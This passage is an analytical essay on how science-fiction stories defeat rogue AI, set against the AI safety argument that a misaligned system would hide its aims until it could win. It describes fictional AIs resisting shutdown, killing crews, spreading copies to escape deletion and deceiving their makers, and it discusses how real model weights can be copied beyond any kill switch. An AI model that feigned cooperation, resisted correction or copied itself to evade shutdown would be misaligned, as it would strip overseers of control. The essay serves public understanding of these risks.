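# How fiction defeats rogue AI, and the argument that there may be no second chance

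## The victory ending and the one-try argument in brief

Many science-fiction films, series and games about an artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control end the same way. The AI turns on the people around it, does a lot of damage and nearly wins. Then the heroes find its weak point and switch it off, load a virus into it or beat it in a last fight. This is a victory ending, in which people defeat a rogue AI after it has turned on them. A rogue AI is one that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend.

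The film scholar Paula Murphy, writing in RTÉ's *Why do so many films show AI going rogue*, calls the AI takeover attempt the most familiar trope in AI film and finds it as early as 1957, in *The Invisible Boy*, where a supercomputer becomes sentient and its inventor announces "the revolt of the machine". She also describes another common device, the "unfinal death", in which people appear to have killed the AI but it comes back later in the film or in the sequel. Their first attempt to stop the machine has failed, but they have survived to make another. A retry is a further attempt that people make after a failure, when they have learned from it and can still act.

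Some AI safety researchers argue that there would be no second chance with a sufficiently capable AI. A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend, would gain nothing from a rebellion it expected to lose, because people would then shut it down or retrain it. A capable one would therefore cooperate until it expected to win. By the time anyone saw the failure, nobody could correct it, so the methods for giving such a system the right goals would have to work the first time lives depended on them.

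In this argument, a decisive strategic advantage is a position from which an AI system, or several together, could disempower humanity if they tried. The first critical try is the first time an AI system is in a position where its misalignment would be fatal or irreversible for humanity. The label "one try" is slightly misleading, since developers can train, test and correct any number of weaker systems beforehand. Some of those systems may cause public but recoverable harm that people can learn from, which researchers call a warning shot. Much of the disagreement is about how well lessons from weaker systems apply to the first one that could disempower humanity.

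A machine does not need feelings to "expect" something in the sense the argument uses. A chess program expects a sacrifice to lose when it rates that line as bad and plays something else. If a misaligned AI weighed its options in roughly this way, it would generally avoid an attack it expected to lose, so the victory ending has to explain why the machine attacked anyway. The writer can say that it was overconfident, in a hurry, or unaware of something the heroes knew. None of these explanations is absurd, since real AI systems misjudge things too, but the ending needs one of them.

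### What there is to switch off

Films often put the AI in one body or one room, so the heroes only have to reach it. Today's AI systems have a different physical form, and much of the argument about shutdown depends on that difference.

The AI models behind today's chatbots are stored as files of numbers called weights. During training, software adjusts the weights a little at a time, over an enormous quantity of text and other data, until the model's output comes close to what the developers want. Researchers can so far only partly work out from the weights what a model will do in a new situation. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights. At two bytes each, 400 billion weights take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with access to the file can copy it, and the copy works as well as the original.

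The file does nothing until a computer loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips, which combine them with the user's input in a very long series of multiplications and produce the output piece by piece. A large model needs more memory than one chip has, so its operator spreads each running copy over several chips, usually in a data centre, a building full of computers with its own large supply of electricity and cooling. Engineers call one running copy an instance. A company with many customers runs a great many instances at once, often in several data centres and partly on rented machines. An instance may also work as an agent, with added software that lets it run commands, use websites and keep notes, so it can pursue a task for hours without a person typing each step.

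Shutdown, in the sense that matters here, is stopping an AI system from running, whether by command, by cutting the power or by destroying the hardware. "Pulling the plug" could refer to several quite different acts of this sort:

- An operator can end one instance. All the others carry on.
- An operator can withdraw the model from service. This stops every instance the operator controls and leaves the weights on disk, ready to run again.
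- Someone can cut the power to a data centre. Everything in the building stops, including whatever hospitals, banks or shops were running there, and instances in other buildings are unaffected.
- The developer can delete the weights, which ends the matter only if no one else has a copy. Some developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to download, and after that nobody can say how many copies exist.

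A kill switch is a mechanism built in advance to shut a system down quickly. It works only on the machines its builders connected to it, so a company may have a good kill switch for its own service and none for a stolen copy.

Some physical facts, however, work against the machine. A stolen copy on a drive does nothing until somebody finds suitable chips to run it on, and those chips are expensive, draw a lot of power and aren't found in most homes. Any running system also depends, for now, on people to keep the electricity on and replace failed parts. How quickly people could find and stop every copy is therefore an uncertain practical question, which both "just unplug it" and "you can't unplug it" ignore.

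Fiction writers have long imagined machines without a single body. In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) had specialists from a Japanese association of science-fiction writers select 115 fictional AI systems, 93 of them from works that first appeared as novels. They then grouped the systems statistically by traits such as language ability, human shape and network connection. One of the four resulting groups is AI as infrastructure. Its 25 members are highly networked, less embodied than the others, and typically run a facility. Skynet, the military AI of the *Terminator* films, is one of them. Every work in the group dates from 1970 or later.

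The copying of AI gets less attention, at least on screen. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018), a hobbyist survey of films and series, ranked 35 lessons that such stories imply about AI by how often they occur. The lesson that AI can be copied, so that small problems become large ones, came 27th.

### How common AI villains are, and how often people beat them

Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* is the broadest count of AI characters in film. It used a trained model to classify more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries by whether the film has an AI character and whether that character is a friend or foe of humanity. By this count, AI characters became much more common in the 1980s and again from the 2010s, and nearly 15 per cent of mainstream films this decade have one. About half of AI characters are villains, and that proportion has stayed constant for some seventy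 years. These figures imply that roughly one mainstream film in fourteen this decade has an AI villain.

These numbers are probably good enough to show the trend but too loose for much else. The article does not report how many films the model marked as having an AI character or how often its labels agreed with a human reader's. "AI character" includes any robot or sentient virtual assistant, so *WALL-E* and the droids of *Star Wars* count alongside HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The model may also miss a minor robot that a film's summary leaves out. The author interprets the even split as a 50 per cent chance, according to the movies, that AI will seek to annihilate us. The data do not support this, because a villain, such as a killer doll that terrorises one family, may have no intention of wiping out humanity.

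The larger gap for this report is that Stat Significant classified characters but not endings. Most other content analyses have the same gap. For *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) took 113 films about AI and robots from IMDb and analysed 565 pages of synopses with software that groups passages by vocabulary. The largest group, 27 per cent of the passages the software could classify, is full of words like "shoot", "gun", "door" and "truck", and the researchers named it "antagonist". That figure is a share of text, so films whose synopses spend pages on chases count for more. The eleven details the researchers recorded for each film are things like director, genre, budget and box office. Osawa and colleagues recorded twenty facts about each fictional system, including its source of energy, but not the outcome of the story. Sci-fi Interfaces ranked 35 lessons, with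 "AI will seek to subjugate us" third and "AI will seek to eliminate humans" fourteenth, but no entry records whether the AI succeeds.

The Pudding's *who killed the world?* (2024) covers endings, though for science fiction in general. Its author took the 200 films and shows with the most IMDb votes from each decade since the 1950s and had GPT-4o answer questions about each plot, including whether the protagonists leave the world better than they found it. In most of the 1950s stories they do. Recent stories tend to start in a much worse world, but the protagonists still improve it by the end. The author checked samples of the answers by hand and concedes that some judgements are subjective. If science fiction as a whole leans this way, stories about AI probably do too, but The Pudding did not analyse them separately.

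The science-fiction writer Jason Boyd sorted 157 AI films by outcome in *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*.

| Outcome | Boyd's definition | Films | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat averted | The AI becomes dangerous and the immediate danger is stopped | 81 | 52% |
| No doom | AI is present and causes no human-ending catastrophe | 56 | 36% |
| Full doom | The AI wins in a meaningful, irreversible way | 20 | 13% |
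| Threat ongoing | The film ends with the danger unresolved | no figure | – |

Leaving aside the 56 films with no looming catastrophe, people survive in 81 of 101, or four out of five. That fits the common impression, and it would be striking if the count were more reliable. Boyd does not explain how he chose the films or who checked the labels, and at one point he puts the dataset at 61 films. He defines a category for unresolved threats but gives no total for it, so he presumably counted those films under other categories. The sample also looks small. If only one in fifty of Stat Significant's 24,000 summaries had an AI character, there would be 480 such films, three times as many as on Boyd's list.

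Some of Boyd's classifications could easily go the other way. He files *The Matrix* under full doom because the machines have already conquered humanity when it begins, although its hero defeats the program that hunts him. He counts the first *Terminator* as a threat averted, "sort of", although the war against the machines is still to come. "Threat averted" is also broader than a victory ending, since it includes stories in which the missiles do not launch. Boyd does not break the 81 films down into shutdowns, viruses and fights.

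The frequency of victory endings is still an impression, supported by one informal tally. Scholars share the impression but haven't counted. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) says that most shows about AI failure follow the *Terminator* pattern, in which a massive AI becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity, but this doesn't tell us how the stories end. Boyd attributes the machine's usual defeat to the needs of mainstream films, which require a crisis and a resolution. Humanity's total defeat is hard to turn into a franchise and hard to send an audience home with.

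### Three separate questions

People who argue about these films tend to run together three questions that call for different kinds of evidence.

Whether a victory ending is plausible depends partly on where the AI's copies are, who can reach them and how fast, and whether the system would resist or would have let things get that far. It also depends on the kind of AI. Switching off a rampaging robot is believable, but it is much less believable that blowing up one building would stop a networked system with a decisive strategic advantage. An implausible ending is not a fault in a story.

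Films cannot settle whether the one-try argument is sound. Even if every victory ending were nonsense, the argument could still fail, for instance if misaligned systems tend to act too early and give themselves away, or if power passes to AI so gradually that people get many chances to correct course. It could also hold if some films got the technical details right, because it is about the first system that could win, and the machine in a victory ending turns out to be one that could not.

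Knowing whether such endings change what viewers believe requires evidence from audiences. Verdict, a trade publication, suggested that the endings of two recent films, *T.I.M.* and *Atlas*, may comfort a public worried about AI. That is a reasonable guess, but the films might instead leave the same public more frightened. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of the research, reports that people use science fiction as a frame of reference when they think about AI, but that its effect on lay people is complex and depends strongly on context.

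## How heroes defeat the machine: switch, virus and final fight

In victory endings, the heroes stop the machine in one of a few ways, each with different requirements. In a switch ending, they take away something the AI needs to run, such as its power, processors or memory. They don't have to understand its software, but somebody has to reach the hardware. In a virus ending, they put something into the machine, usually code, that disables or traps it. Code can travel where the heroes can't, which suits an AI that has spread through a network, but somebody has to write it and get the machine to take it in. In a final fight, they destroy the machine's bodies and weapons by force. They need no special knowledge of how it works, but they have to find all of it and destroy it faster than it can rebuild.

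Films mix these freely, and at least one well-known film ends with the heroes doing none of them.

### The switch: HAL 9000

Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) has probably the best-known switch ending. The computer HAL 9000 runs the spacecraft Discovery One on its way to Jupiter. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three more are in hibernation.

The trouble starts when HAL reports that a control device for the ship's antenna is about to fail. Bowman goes out in a pod to fetch the part and finds nothing wrong with it. HAL suggests putting it back and letting it fail so that they can trace the fault. Results from a twin 9000 computer at Mission Control indicate that HAL is mistaken, but HAL attributes the discrepancy to human error.

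Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod to talk in private. They order HAL to rotate the pod, and when nothing happens they conclude that HAL can't hear them. They agree to disconnect it if it proves to be wrong, but HAL reads their lips.

When Poole goes out to replace the part, HAL takes control of his pod, attacks him with it and severs his air line. Bowman goes out in a second pod to recover him, without a helmet. HAL then switches off the life support of the three sleeping crew members and refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman uses the pod's mechanical arms to open the emergency airlock, lines the pod up with it and blows off the pod's door. The escaping air throws him across the vacuum into the ship. He climbs into HAL's core and removes its modules one by one while HAL pleads with him to stop. HAL reverts to its earliest programming, gives the date it became operational and sings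 "Daisy Bell" until it goes silent.

For this to work, HAL's hardware had to be on board and small enough for one man to dismantle by hand. Bowman also needed a way in that HAL did not control. In the novel by Arthur C. Clarke, who co-wrote the screenplay, HAL vents the ship's atmosphere into space, and Bowman survives by reaching an emergency chamber with its own oxygen and a spare suit. In both versions, he lives because some safety equipment works without the computer.

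Bowman's victory is also limited, because he shuts down only one instance of HAL and the twin on Earth is unaffected. In Clarke's sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two*, HAL's designer boards the abandoned ship and starts HAL again. None of this matters to Bowman, because only the instance on his ship can kill him.

*2001* is unusual because HAL finds out about the plan to disconnect it. A switch ending is easiest to believe when the machine doesn't know what the heroes intend, but HAL kills four of the five people who could disconnect it. On the most natural reading of the film, the talk of disconnection provokes the attack, though Kubrick left HAL's motives ambiguous. Clarke's novel adds another cause. HAL had orders to hide the mission's true purpose from Bowman and Poole, which conflicted with its general duty to relay information accurately, and killing the crew would remove the need to lie to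 them.

HAL pursues its own goals badly. The one-try argument is about a machine that, in HAL's place, would have admitted its mistake about the antenna, gone back to being a dependable crew member and waited to act until nobody was outside in a pod that could open an airlock.

### The virus: the Entity, VIKI and Samaritan

The Entity, the rogue AI in Christopher McQuarrie's *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), has spread through the world's networks and has no core that the heroes can enter. It is taking over the nuclear arsenals, and in three days it will control the last of them and launch the missiles.

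The heroes' plan has several parts, and each depends on the one before:

- Luther Stickell, the team's hacker, writes a piece of malware called the Poison Pill.
- The pill has to be joined to the Podkova, a module holding the Entity's source code, which lies in a sunken Russian submarine. Ethan Hunt, the team's leader, already has the key but not the location. A former CIA analyst, exiled to an island in the Bering Sea, happens to have memorised the coordinates.
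- The Entity means to survive the nuclear war in a digital bunker in South Africa. If Hunt connects the pill to the module at the right time, the Entity will enter a small optical drive that it takes for the bunker's mainframe.
- Grace, a former thief on Hunt's team, has to trap it there before it can get out again.

SlashFilm's *Mission*, a guide to the ending, describes this as a "one in a trillion" chance that depends on timing to within milliseconds. Most of the plan then goes wrong. Gabriel, a human agent whom the Entity has cast off, steals the pill and leaves Luther to die with a bomb. He ambushes the team at the bunker with another bomb, and the CIA director arrives with armed men because he wants the Entity for himself. Hunt chases Gabriel from one biplane to another, takes back the pill and plugs it into the module while falling under a parachute. Grace traps the Entity just before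 the launch.

The Entity's own plan makes it vulnerable. A nuclear war would presumably wreck most of the networks it runs on, so it has to gather itself into a single safe place before starting one. If it had stayed spread out and only held the arsenals as a threat, the heroes would have had no drive to lure it into. Earlier in the film, it also shows Hunt visions of the coming apocalypse and demands access to the bunker. CinemaBlend's *A Lot Of Mission*, an opinion piece about the ending, argues that by showing Hunt its plan, the Entity gives him the means to defeat it.

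People must also still be able to make decisions. The American president's advisers urge her to launch a pre-emptive strike, but she refuses. The strike would have killed millions whatever happened in the bunker. One of the Entity's human followers then attacks her, which gives the Entity time to take the last arsenal.

McQuarrie and his co-writer give the plan a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. Taken literally, this means that if a million worlds each tried it once, the probability that even one would succeed is about one in a million. Nobody in the film has calculated the figure, which is a way of calling the plan nearly hopeless. Still, the ending is more candid than most victory endings, because the audience learns that the team is expected to lose before watching it win.

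The team does not destroy the Entity. In the last scene, Grace hands Hunt the drive in Trafalgar Square and he walks off into the crowd. SlashFilm finds it intriguing that the AI is contained but still exists, though the same article describes the world as free of its control for good. CinemaBlend argues that the Entity needs a minder, that only Hunt can resist its persuasion, and that everyone who wants to possess it would hunt him if he reappeared. That seems the better reading. The team has done the equivalent of withdrawing a real model from service and keeping the file, so the world's safety depends on nobody ever plugging in the drive.

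The machine in Alex Proyas's *I, Robot* (2004) takes less ingenuity to defeat because it is less spread out than it appears. VIKI, a robot manufacturer's central computer, concludes that people will cause their own extinction if left alone, so it sends the company's newest robots, the NS-5s, to impose a curfew on American cities. VIKI directs thousands of them over a permanent network link from one core in the company's headquarters. The detective Del Spooner fights his way in and injects the core with nanites, microscopic machines that destroy it as a computer virus would. Every NS-5 immediately returns to its normal programming.

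Spooner succeeds because Alfred Lanning, the company's co-founder, had foreseen what VIKI would do and prepared for it. VIKI was keeping Lanning under close control, so he built a robot, Sonny, with no link to the company's network and the ability to disobey its built-in laws. He then had Sonny kill him, knowing that his death would bring in Spooner, who already distrusted robots. The plot depends on VIKI overlooking the one robot Lanning built to stop it, even though it was watching him closely.

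The television series *Person of Interest* treats the problem of copies more seriously than either film. Its last two episodes, broadcast in June 2016, set two AIs against each other. Harold Finch, a programmer, built the Machine for the United States government to predict terrorist attacks and other killings. The other AI, Samaritan, is gaining control of the world. Finch has a virus, ICE-9, that can destroy Samaritan, but it will also destroy the Machine and damage computers across the country.

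He uploads the virus at Fort Meade, the military base that houses the National Security Agency, but it will not start without a password in his voice, and he hesitates. The Machine shows him how the world would look if he had never built it. Samaritan would still exist, and nothing would oppose it. The Machine could have imitated his voice, but it leaves the choice to him, and he speaks the password.

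The virus spreads but doesn't finish Samaritan, which has stored a protected copy of itself in a Federal Reserve bank. Finch and his partner John Reese bluff their way into the vault and load the virus there too. Samaritan then sends a compressed copy from an antenna on a Manhattan roof to a Russian satellite. Reese reaches the roof and uploads a copy of the Machine to follow it, but Samaritan has called in a missile that hits the building and kills him. The Machine's copy destroys Samaritan's copy in orbit.

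Each time Finch's team clears Samaritan from one hiding place, it already has another, so a virus that people had to carry by hand would always have arrived too late. The team can follow Samaritan to the satellite only because they have an AI of their own.

### The final fight: Ultron

In Joss Whedon's *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), the inventor Tony Stark and the scientist Bruce Banner create Ultron to defend the Earth, using an artificial intelligence they have found inside an alien gem. Ultron decides that the best way to defend the planet is to get rid of humanity. The film ends in a battle, but the battle alone would not have been enough, because Ultron runs many robot bodies at once and can move through the internet.

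In the last act, Ultron has built an engine under a city in the fictional country of Sokovia. The engine lifts a large part of the city into the sky so that Ultron can drop it like an asteroid. The Avengers, a team of superheroes, have to guard the trigger that would send the city down while they evacuate the inhabitants and destroy every robot, since a single surviving robot would let Ultron start again.

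The plan nearly fails when Wanda Maximoff, whose brother has just died in the fighting, leaves the trigger she is guarding to destroy Ultron's main body. One of the remaining robots reaches the trigger, and the city falls. Stark and Thor overload the engine and shatter the land before it can hit the ground in one piece. Afterwards, an android called Vision tracks down the last robot in the woods and destroys it alone.

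Vision has already shut Ultron out of the internet, which matters more than any of the shooting. Otherwise, the Avengers could have destroyed every robot in Sokovia while a copy of Ultron carried on elsewhere. The Avengers' victory also depends on Ultron putting its remaining forces within their reach. It needs robots to defend the engine, but it has little reason to keep none in reserve on another continent.

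Destroying every robot is hard even if each one is unlikely to escape. Suppose there are 300 robots and each independently has a one per cent chance of escaping. The probability that none escapes is 0.99^300, or about five per cent, so the heroes would lose the war about nineteen times out of twenty. Whedon handles this by letting one robot get away and having Vision find it.

Vision exists because of an earlier stroke of luck. Ultron had the android built as a better body for itself, but the Avengers stole it before Ultron's upload finished. A 2021 episode of Marvel's animated series *What If...?* shows the other outcome, in which Ultron gets the body and wipes out all life in the universe. In Marvel's own stories, then, avoiding total defeat depended on interrupting one upload, well before the final fight.

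### The machine that learns better: *WarGames*

John Badham's *WarGames* (1983) fits none of the three forms, and its characters consider switching the machine off but reject the idea. The film opens with a surprise drill in which many American missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys. In response, engineers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, replace the officers in the silos with WOPR, a supercomputer that plays simulated wars and learns from them.

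David Lightman, a schoolboy hacker looking for a computer game company, connects to WOPR by accident and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. WOPR does not distinguish the game from reality. After Lightman disconnects, it keeps playing to win and shows nonexistent Soviet bombers and submarines on NORAD's screens.

Lightman and Stephen Falken, the researcher behind WOPR's games, prevent the first disaster by persuading the officers not to retaliate until somebody confirms that real warheads have landed. Three bases shown under attack on the screens report that they are unharmed. WOPR then starts trying launch codes by brute force so that it can fire the missiles itself, and nobody can log in to stop it. Somebody suggests disconnecting the computer, but the others reject the idea because the silos will launch everything if WOPR goes down, a mechanism engineers call fail-deadly.

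Falken and Lightman set WOPR to play noughts and crosses against itself. It plays game after game to a draw and learns that some games have no winner. After finding the launch codes, it runs through all its war plans in the same way and finds that each is a draw too. It gives up control of the missiles and proposes a game of chess.

WOPR is a rogue AI, and people do avoid catastrophe, but this isn't a victory ending by the definition used here because nobody shuts WOPR down, infects it or beats it. It would fit Jason Boyd's looser category of threats averted.

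The method works because WOPR wants to win and wrongly believes it can win a nuclear war. Noughts and crosses corrects that belief without changing WOPR's aim. The lesson saves people only if WOPR applies it to nuclear strategy, does so before it uses the launch codes, and prefers not playing to playing for a draw. Falken's lesson would not have stopped a machine that wanted to launch the missiles for some other reason. The film is therefore a much better example of how to treat a machine with mistaken beliefs than one with bad goals.

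Clarke's *2010* has a similar scene. The astronauts need HAL's help to escape, which will leave HAL behind to be destroyed. HAL's designer tells it the truth and it agrees to help. By then only HAL's information needs correcting, because the conflicting orders have gone and its remaining aims are compatible with the crew's.

### What has to be true for the heroes to win

The stories differ a great deal, but most of their victories draw on the same few assumptions:

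1. The machine sits in one place or has one weak point. HAL and VIKI each have a core. The Entity has a weak point only while it is moving into the bunker, and Ultron has one only after Vision has closed off the internet.
2. People know the weak point. Usually somebody who built the machine, or who once worked for the right agency, is there to tell them.
3. People notice in time. They learn that the machine is dangerous while it can still lose.
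4. The machine fails to foresee or prevent the decisive move.
5. Shutdown costs less than defeat. What people lose along with the machine has to be something they can bear to lose.
6. People are still able to act. Somebody is alive, free and within reach of the weak point, and has the authority or the nerve to use it.

Heroes can use a virus or a fight to defeat a machine that has no single core, and in *WarGames* they win without a weak point to attack. In most of these stories, however, they need nearly all six assumptions to hold at once. If each assumption independently held four times out of five, all six would hold together about a quarter of the time. They are not independent, though, because a machine clever enough to hide its intentions is probably also clever enough to protect its weak point, so assumptions 3 and 4 are likely to fail together.

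The writers seem aware of the fourth. Kubrick and Clarke let HAL learn of the plan and then had to find Bowman a way in that HAL had overlooked. In *Person of Interest*, Samaritan foresees the virus and hides a copy. The Entity expects Hunt's interference and still falls for the drive. This is the hardest of the three to believe, though the writers at least acknowledge that in the odds they give.

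*WarGames* gives the fifth assumption its most serious treatment. Its engineers were understandably worried about officers who would not fire, and they built a system in which shutdown is as bad as defeat. *Person of Interest* treats the harm done by shutdown as a moral question. Finch has to accept damage to the whole country and the loss of something he made and cares about, and the Machine uses simulations to convince him that this is justified. *2001* passes over the consequences of shutdown, and Bowman reaches Jupiter without HAL even though HAL ran the ship.

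Hardly anyone in these stories questions the third assumption. Ultron attacks its makers soon after it comes to life. VIKI puts robots on the streets and the population under curfew, and the Entity sends its enemy a vision of the end of the world. HAL is a partial exception, because its first sign of trouble is a disputed report about a spare part, and two careful men act on it. In every case the machine shows its hostility while people can still do something about it. Under the one-try argument, a capable machine would not do this, so the real dispute is over the assumption that writers make with the least effort.

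When a story badly strains the assumptions, it usually gives the heroes a machine of their own. The Machine chases Samaritan into orbit, and Vision locks Ultron out of the internet. JARVIS, Stark's earlier AI, spends much of *Age of Ultron* changing nuclear launch codes so that Ultron can't use them. Sonny plays a similar but smaller role in *I, Robot*. People with only their own speed and strength could not have won these fights. This adds another assumption, that somebody has already built an AI of comparable ability that stays on the human side, and no one in these stories has to prove that it will.

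### Why writers keep using it

A computer that has stopped looks much like one that is running, so film-makers give the machine a physical form they can show on screen. HAL has a camera lens with a red and yellow dot, and a core that Bowman can take apart by hand. The designers of *WarGames* modelled WOPR's cabinet on tabulating machines and military furniture from the 1940s and 1950s, and a crew member sat inside it, typing on an Apple II. The Entity has no body, but Grace ends up holding it in her hand. Writers who need to show the machine's defeat therefore tend to give it a single weak point, whatever the state of computing at the time.

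Suspense also needs a deadline. WOPR finds its launch codes one character at a time on a screen that everyone in the room can see. SlashFilm describes nearly the whole last hour of *The Final Reckoning* as a single set piece, with a ticking bomb and a last-second rescue. Heroes nearly always notice the danger just in time, because noticing a year early would remove the climax and noticing too late would rule out victory. Some scholars expect a real AI takeover to succeed or fail quickly and to be a by-product of the machine's own goals, with no malice towards people, which would make it hard to dramatise.

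The ending also has to feel finished, and a machine going silent achieves this quickly. Writers often leave room for a sequel. *Person of Interest* ends with a copy of the Machine back on Earth and ringing a payphone, and *The Final Reckoning* ends with the Entity in Hunt's pocket. Jonathan Nolan, who created *Person of Interest*, did not want everyone to survive, because he thought happy endings for all the characters would make the finale meaningless. When asked how anyone stops an unstoppable force, he said it takes a great deal of sacrifice. Luther's and Reese's deaths make a very unlikely victory feel earned, although a hero's death does not make the plan more likely to work.

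## Stories with a second attempt and stories without one

Heroes usually fail in their first attempt to defeat a rogue AI, sometimes badly, and then try something else. A second attempt needs survivors who can still act and have learned from the failure. Some writers meet these conditions within a single film, and others use a sequel or time travel. In a smaller group of stories, the conditions are missing and people lose.

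### Failing and regrouping

In many films, the characters fail in the middle and try again in the last act. In Mike Rianda's animated film *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021), a phone assistant called PAL sends robots to round up all of humanity. The Mitchells, the only family still free, get a code that will shut the robots down and try to upload it from a shopping mall. The upload fails because they have to wreck the mall's router to save themselves. They then travel to PAL's headquarters, where the daughter, Katie, ends the uprising by dropping the phone that houses PAL into a glass of water. The family loses nothing at the mall that matters later, and PAL is still in a single phone that a person can pick up.

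*Avengers: Age of Ultron* has the same structure. The Avengers lose badly in South Africa and hide on a team member's farm until they are ready to fight again. Ultron doesn't follow them because it is having a better body built. A machine that saw the Avengers as its main threat would presumably have gone after them first. A second attempt in the last act nearly always needs an opponent that beats the heroes and then leaves them alone for a while.

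In a sequel, the machine often gets a second chance too. HAL comes back in *2010*, and Murphy's article for RTÉ describes a similar pattern in the Netflix film *Atlas* (2024), whose heroine has to kill an AI named Casca twice. Harlan, the leader of that film's AI uprising, gives up the first fight and flees to another planet after three million people have died, which gives humanity a second chance to fight. In *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), the killer doll from the first film has survived as software. Its inventor builds it a new body because she needs its help against a military robot based on the same technology.

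### The *Terminator* films

In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet, the rogue AI, makes the second attempt. It is an American defence network that has started a nuclear war and is exterminating the survivors. By 2029 the human resistance under John Connor has broken its defences, so Skynet sends a cyborg assassin, the Terminator, back to 1984 to kill Connor's mother, Sarah, before he is born. The resistance sends a soldier, Kyle Reese, to protect her. Reese dies, Sarah crushes the Terminator in a hydraulic press, and the future is unchanged, with the nuclear war still to come.

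Nobody in the film stops that war. Sarah and Reese protect a victory that people will win by surviving the attack and fighting for decades. The resistance gets this chance because Skynet fails to kill everyone at the start.

*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) gives people a second attempt of their own. It also changes the reason for the war. In the first film, Reese says only that Skynet saw all people as a threat and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. In the sequel, Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes over strategic decisions from human officers. It learns rapidly and becomes self-aware at 2.14 a.m. on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet responds by firing missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterstrike will destroy its enemies in the United States. The operators have had 25 days of normal service to notice a problem, but Skynet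 already controls the missiles when they try to stop it.

The Conversation's *Terminator 2 in 3D reminds us what we've still to learn* suggests that Skynet may have reacted exactly as its designers set it up to do, by defending against all attacks. This would explain why it treats a shutdown as hostile. It does not fully explain why it launches missiles, because doing so invites a nuclear strike on the United States, which it was built to defend. Skynet would have to be defending itself without regard for the country. Either way, the attempt to switch it off starts the war.

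The heroes learn all this from a Terminator that the resistance has captured, reprogrammed and sent back. It tells Sarah that Skynet will depend on a processor designed by Miles Dyson, an engineer at Cyberdyne. Dyson has been working from the damaged chip and arm of the first Terminator, so Skynet's failed attempt to kill Sarah has supplied the parts for its own invention. Sarah sets out to kill Dyson but can't do it. When he hears what his work will lead to, he helps the group break into the laboratory and dies setting off the explosives. The reprogrammed Terminator then has Sarah lower it into molten steel so that nobody can copy its chip.

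Dyson's consent makes the plan much easier. VICE's *Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong*, an essay that compares the films with the current AI industry, praises him as a maker who gives his life to undo his own work. Its writer doubts that the heads of today's AI companies would do the same, though this is a guess about their character. The plan also depends on everything needed to build Skynet being in one building, with no copies elsewhere.

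The time machine matters most, because it lets people learn from a failure that killed nearly everyone who could have learned from it. Sarah knows the date of the war and the names of the company and the engineer only because the war has already happened once. Without the time machine, the story would be a failed shutdown followed by a 32-year war.

Cameron and his co-writer, William Wisher, wrote the script to rule out a sequel. But the film grossed about $520 million, and within a year Mario Kassar, who ran the production company, announced plans for another. Cameron had foreseen "some economic pressure" of this kind. KQED, a public broadcaster in California, counts six films, a television series, two web series and innumerable games about the war against the machines, not including an animated series from 2024. Each new instalment needs the war to be possible again, whatever the heroes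 achieved in the last one.

The third film, Jonathan Mostow's *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), undoes the earlier victory and leaves the heroes with no single target to destroy. Cyber Research Systems, the US military's in-house software developer, has taken over the work using Cyberdyne's patents. A computer virus is spreading through servers around the world, and the general in charge, under pressure from his superiors, activates Skynet to remove it, but the virus is Skynet. John Connor and the general's daughter, Kate Brewster, fight their way to a mountain bunker to destroy what they believe is Skynet's core, and find an old fallout shelter with decades-old equipment. Skynet has no core because it is software running on computers all over the world. The general sent them to the bunker only so that they would live. The missiles launch, and Connor starts answering frightened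 calls on the radio.

*Terminator 3* is one of the few big-budget AI films in which the heroes fail to prevent the disaster, and their failure has a sounder technical explanation than the victories in most such films. The explanation's weakness is that a nuclear war would destroy many of the computers Skynet runs on. *The Final Reckoning* builds its plot around that problem, but *Terminator 3* ignores it. The defeat isn't final, because two people with the right skills are alive in a bunker with a working radio.

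Later *Terminator* stories reopen the fight in other ways. In *Terminator Salvation* (2009), the resistance obtains a radio signal that supposedly deactivates the machines, but Skynet invented the signal and leaked it. When the commanders transmit it, a machine traces them to their submarine and kills them all. The trap works because they badly want a kill switch to exist. The resistance gets another attempt only because some of its members doubted the plan and Connor persuaded the other units not to join the attack. In the comic *The Terminator: Tempest*, the resistance does destroy Skynet's master control, but the remaining bases keep fighting because they don't need a leader, so nobody can surrender for them.

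*Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) ignores the third film and its successors and treats the destruction of Cyberdyne as a success. Skynet never exists, but somebody else builds Legion, an AI for cyberwarfare, which turns on people in much the same way. If the danger comes from a kind of machine that many organisations want, destroying one laboratory does little more than delay it.

### Trying 117 times

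Gore Verbinski's comedy *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2026) gives its hero repeated attempts through time travel. Sam Rockwell plays a man from the future who takes the customers of a Los Angeles diner hostage and asks for volunteers to prevent an AI takeover. Deep Focus Review's *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* reports that he has attempted the mission 117 times, with a different combination of the same customers each time. According to Cinema Television Music's *Verbinski* (2026), he believes that nobody can stop the AI, because superintelligence arrives in every timeline, and that people can only contain it with safety protocols that nobody will devise for another fifty years. He has brought the code with him on a USB stick.

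Repeated attempts greatly improve the odds. If a plan has one chance in a hundred and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in 117 attempts is 1 − 0.99^117, or about 69 per cent. His real odds should be better, because he also learns. He knows, for instance, that hired killers or rabid dogs tend to attack at a certain point near the end.

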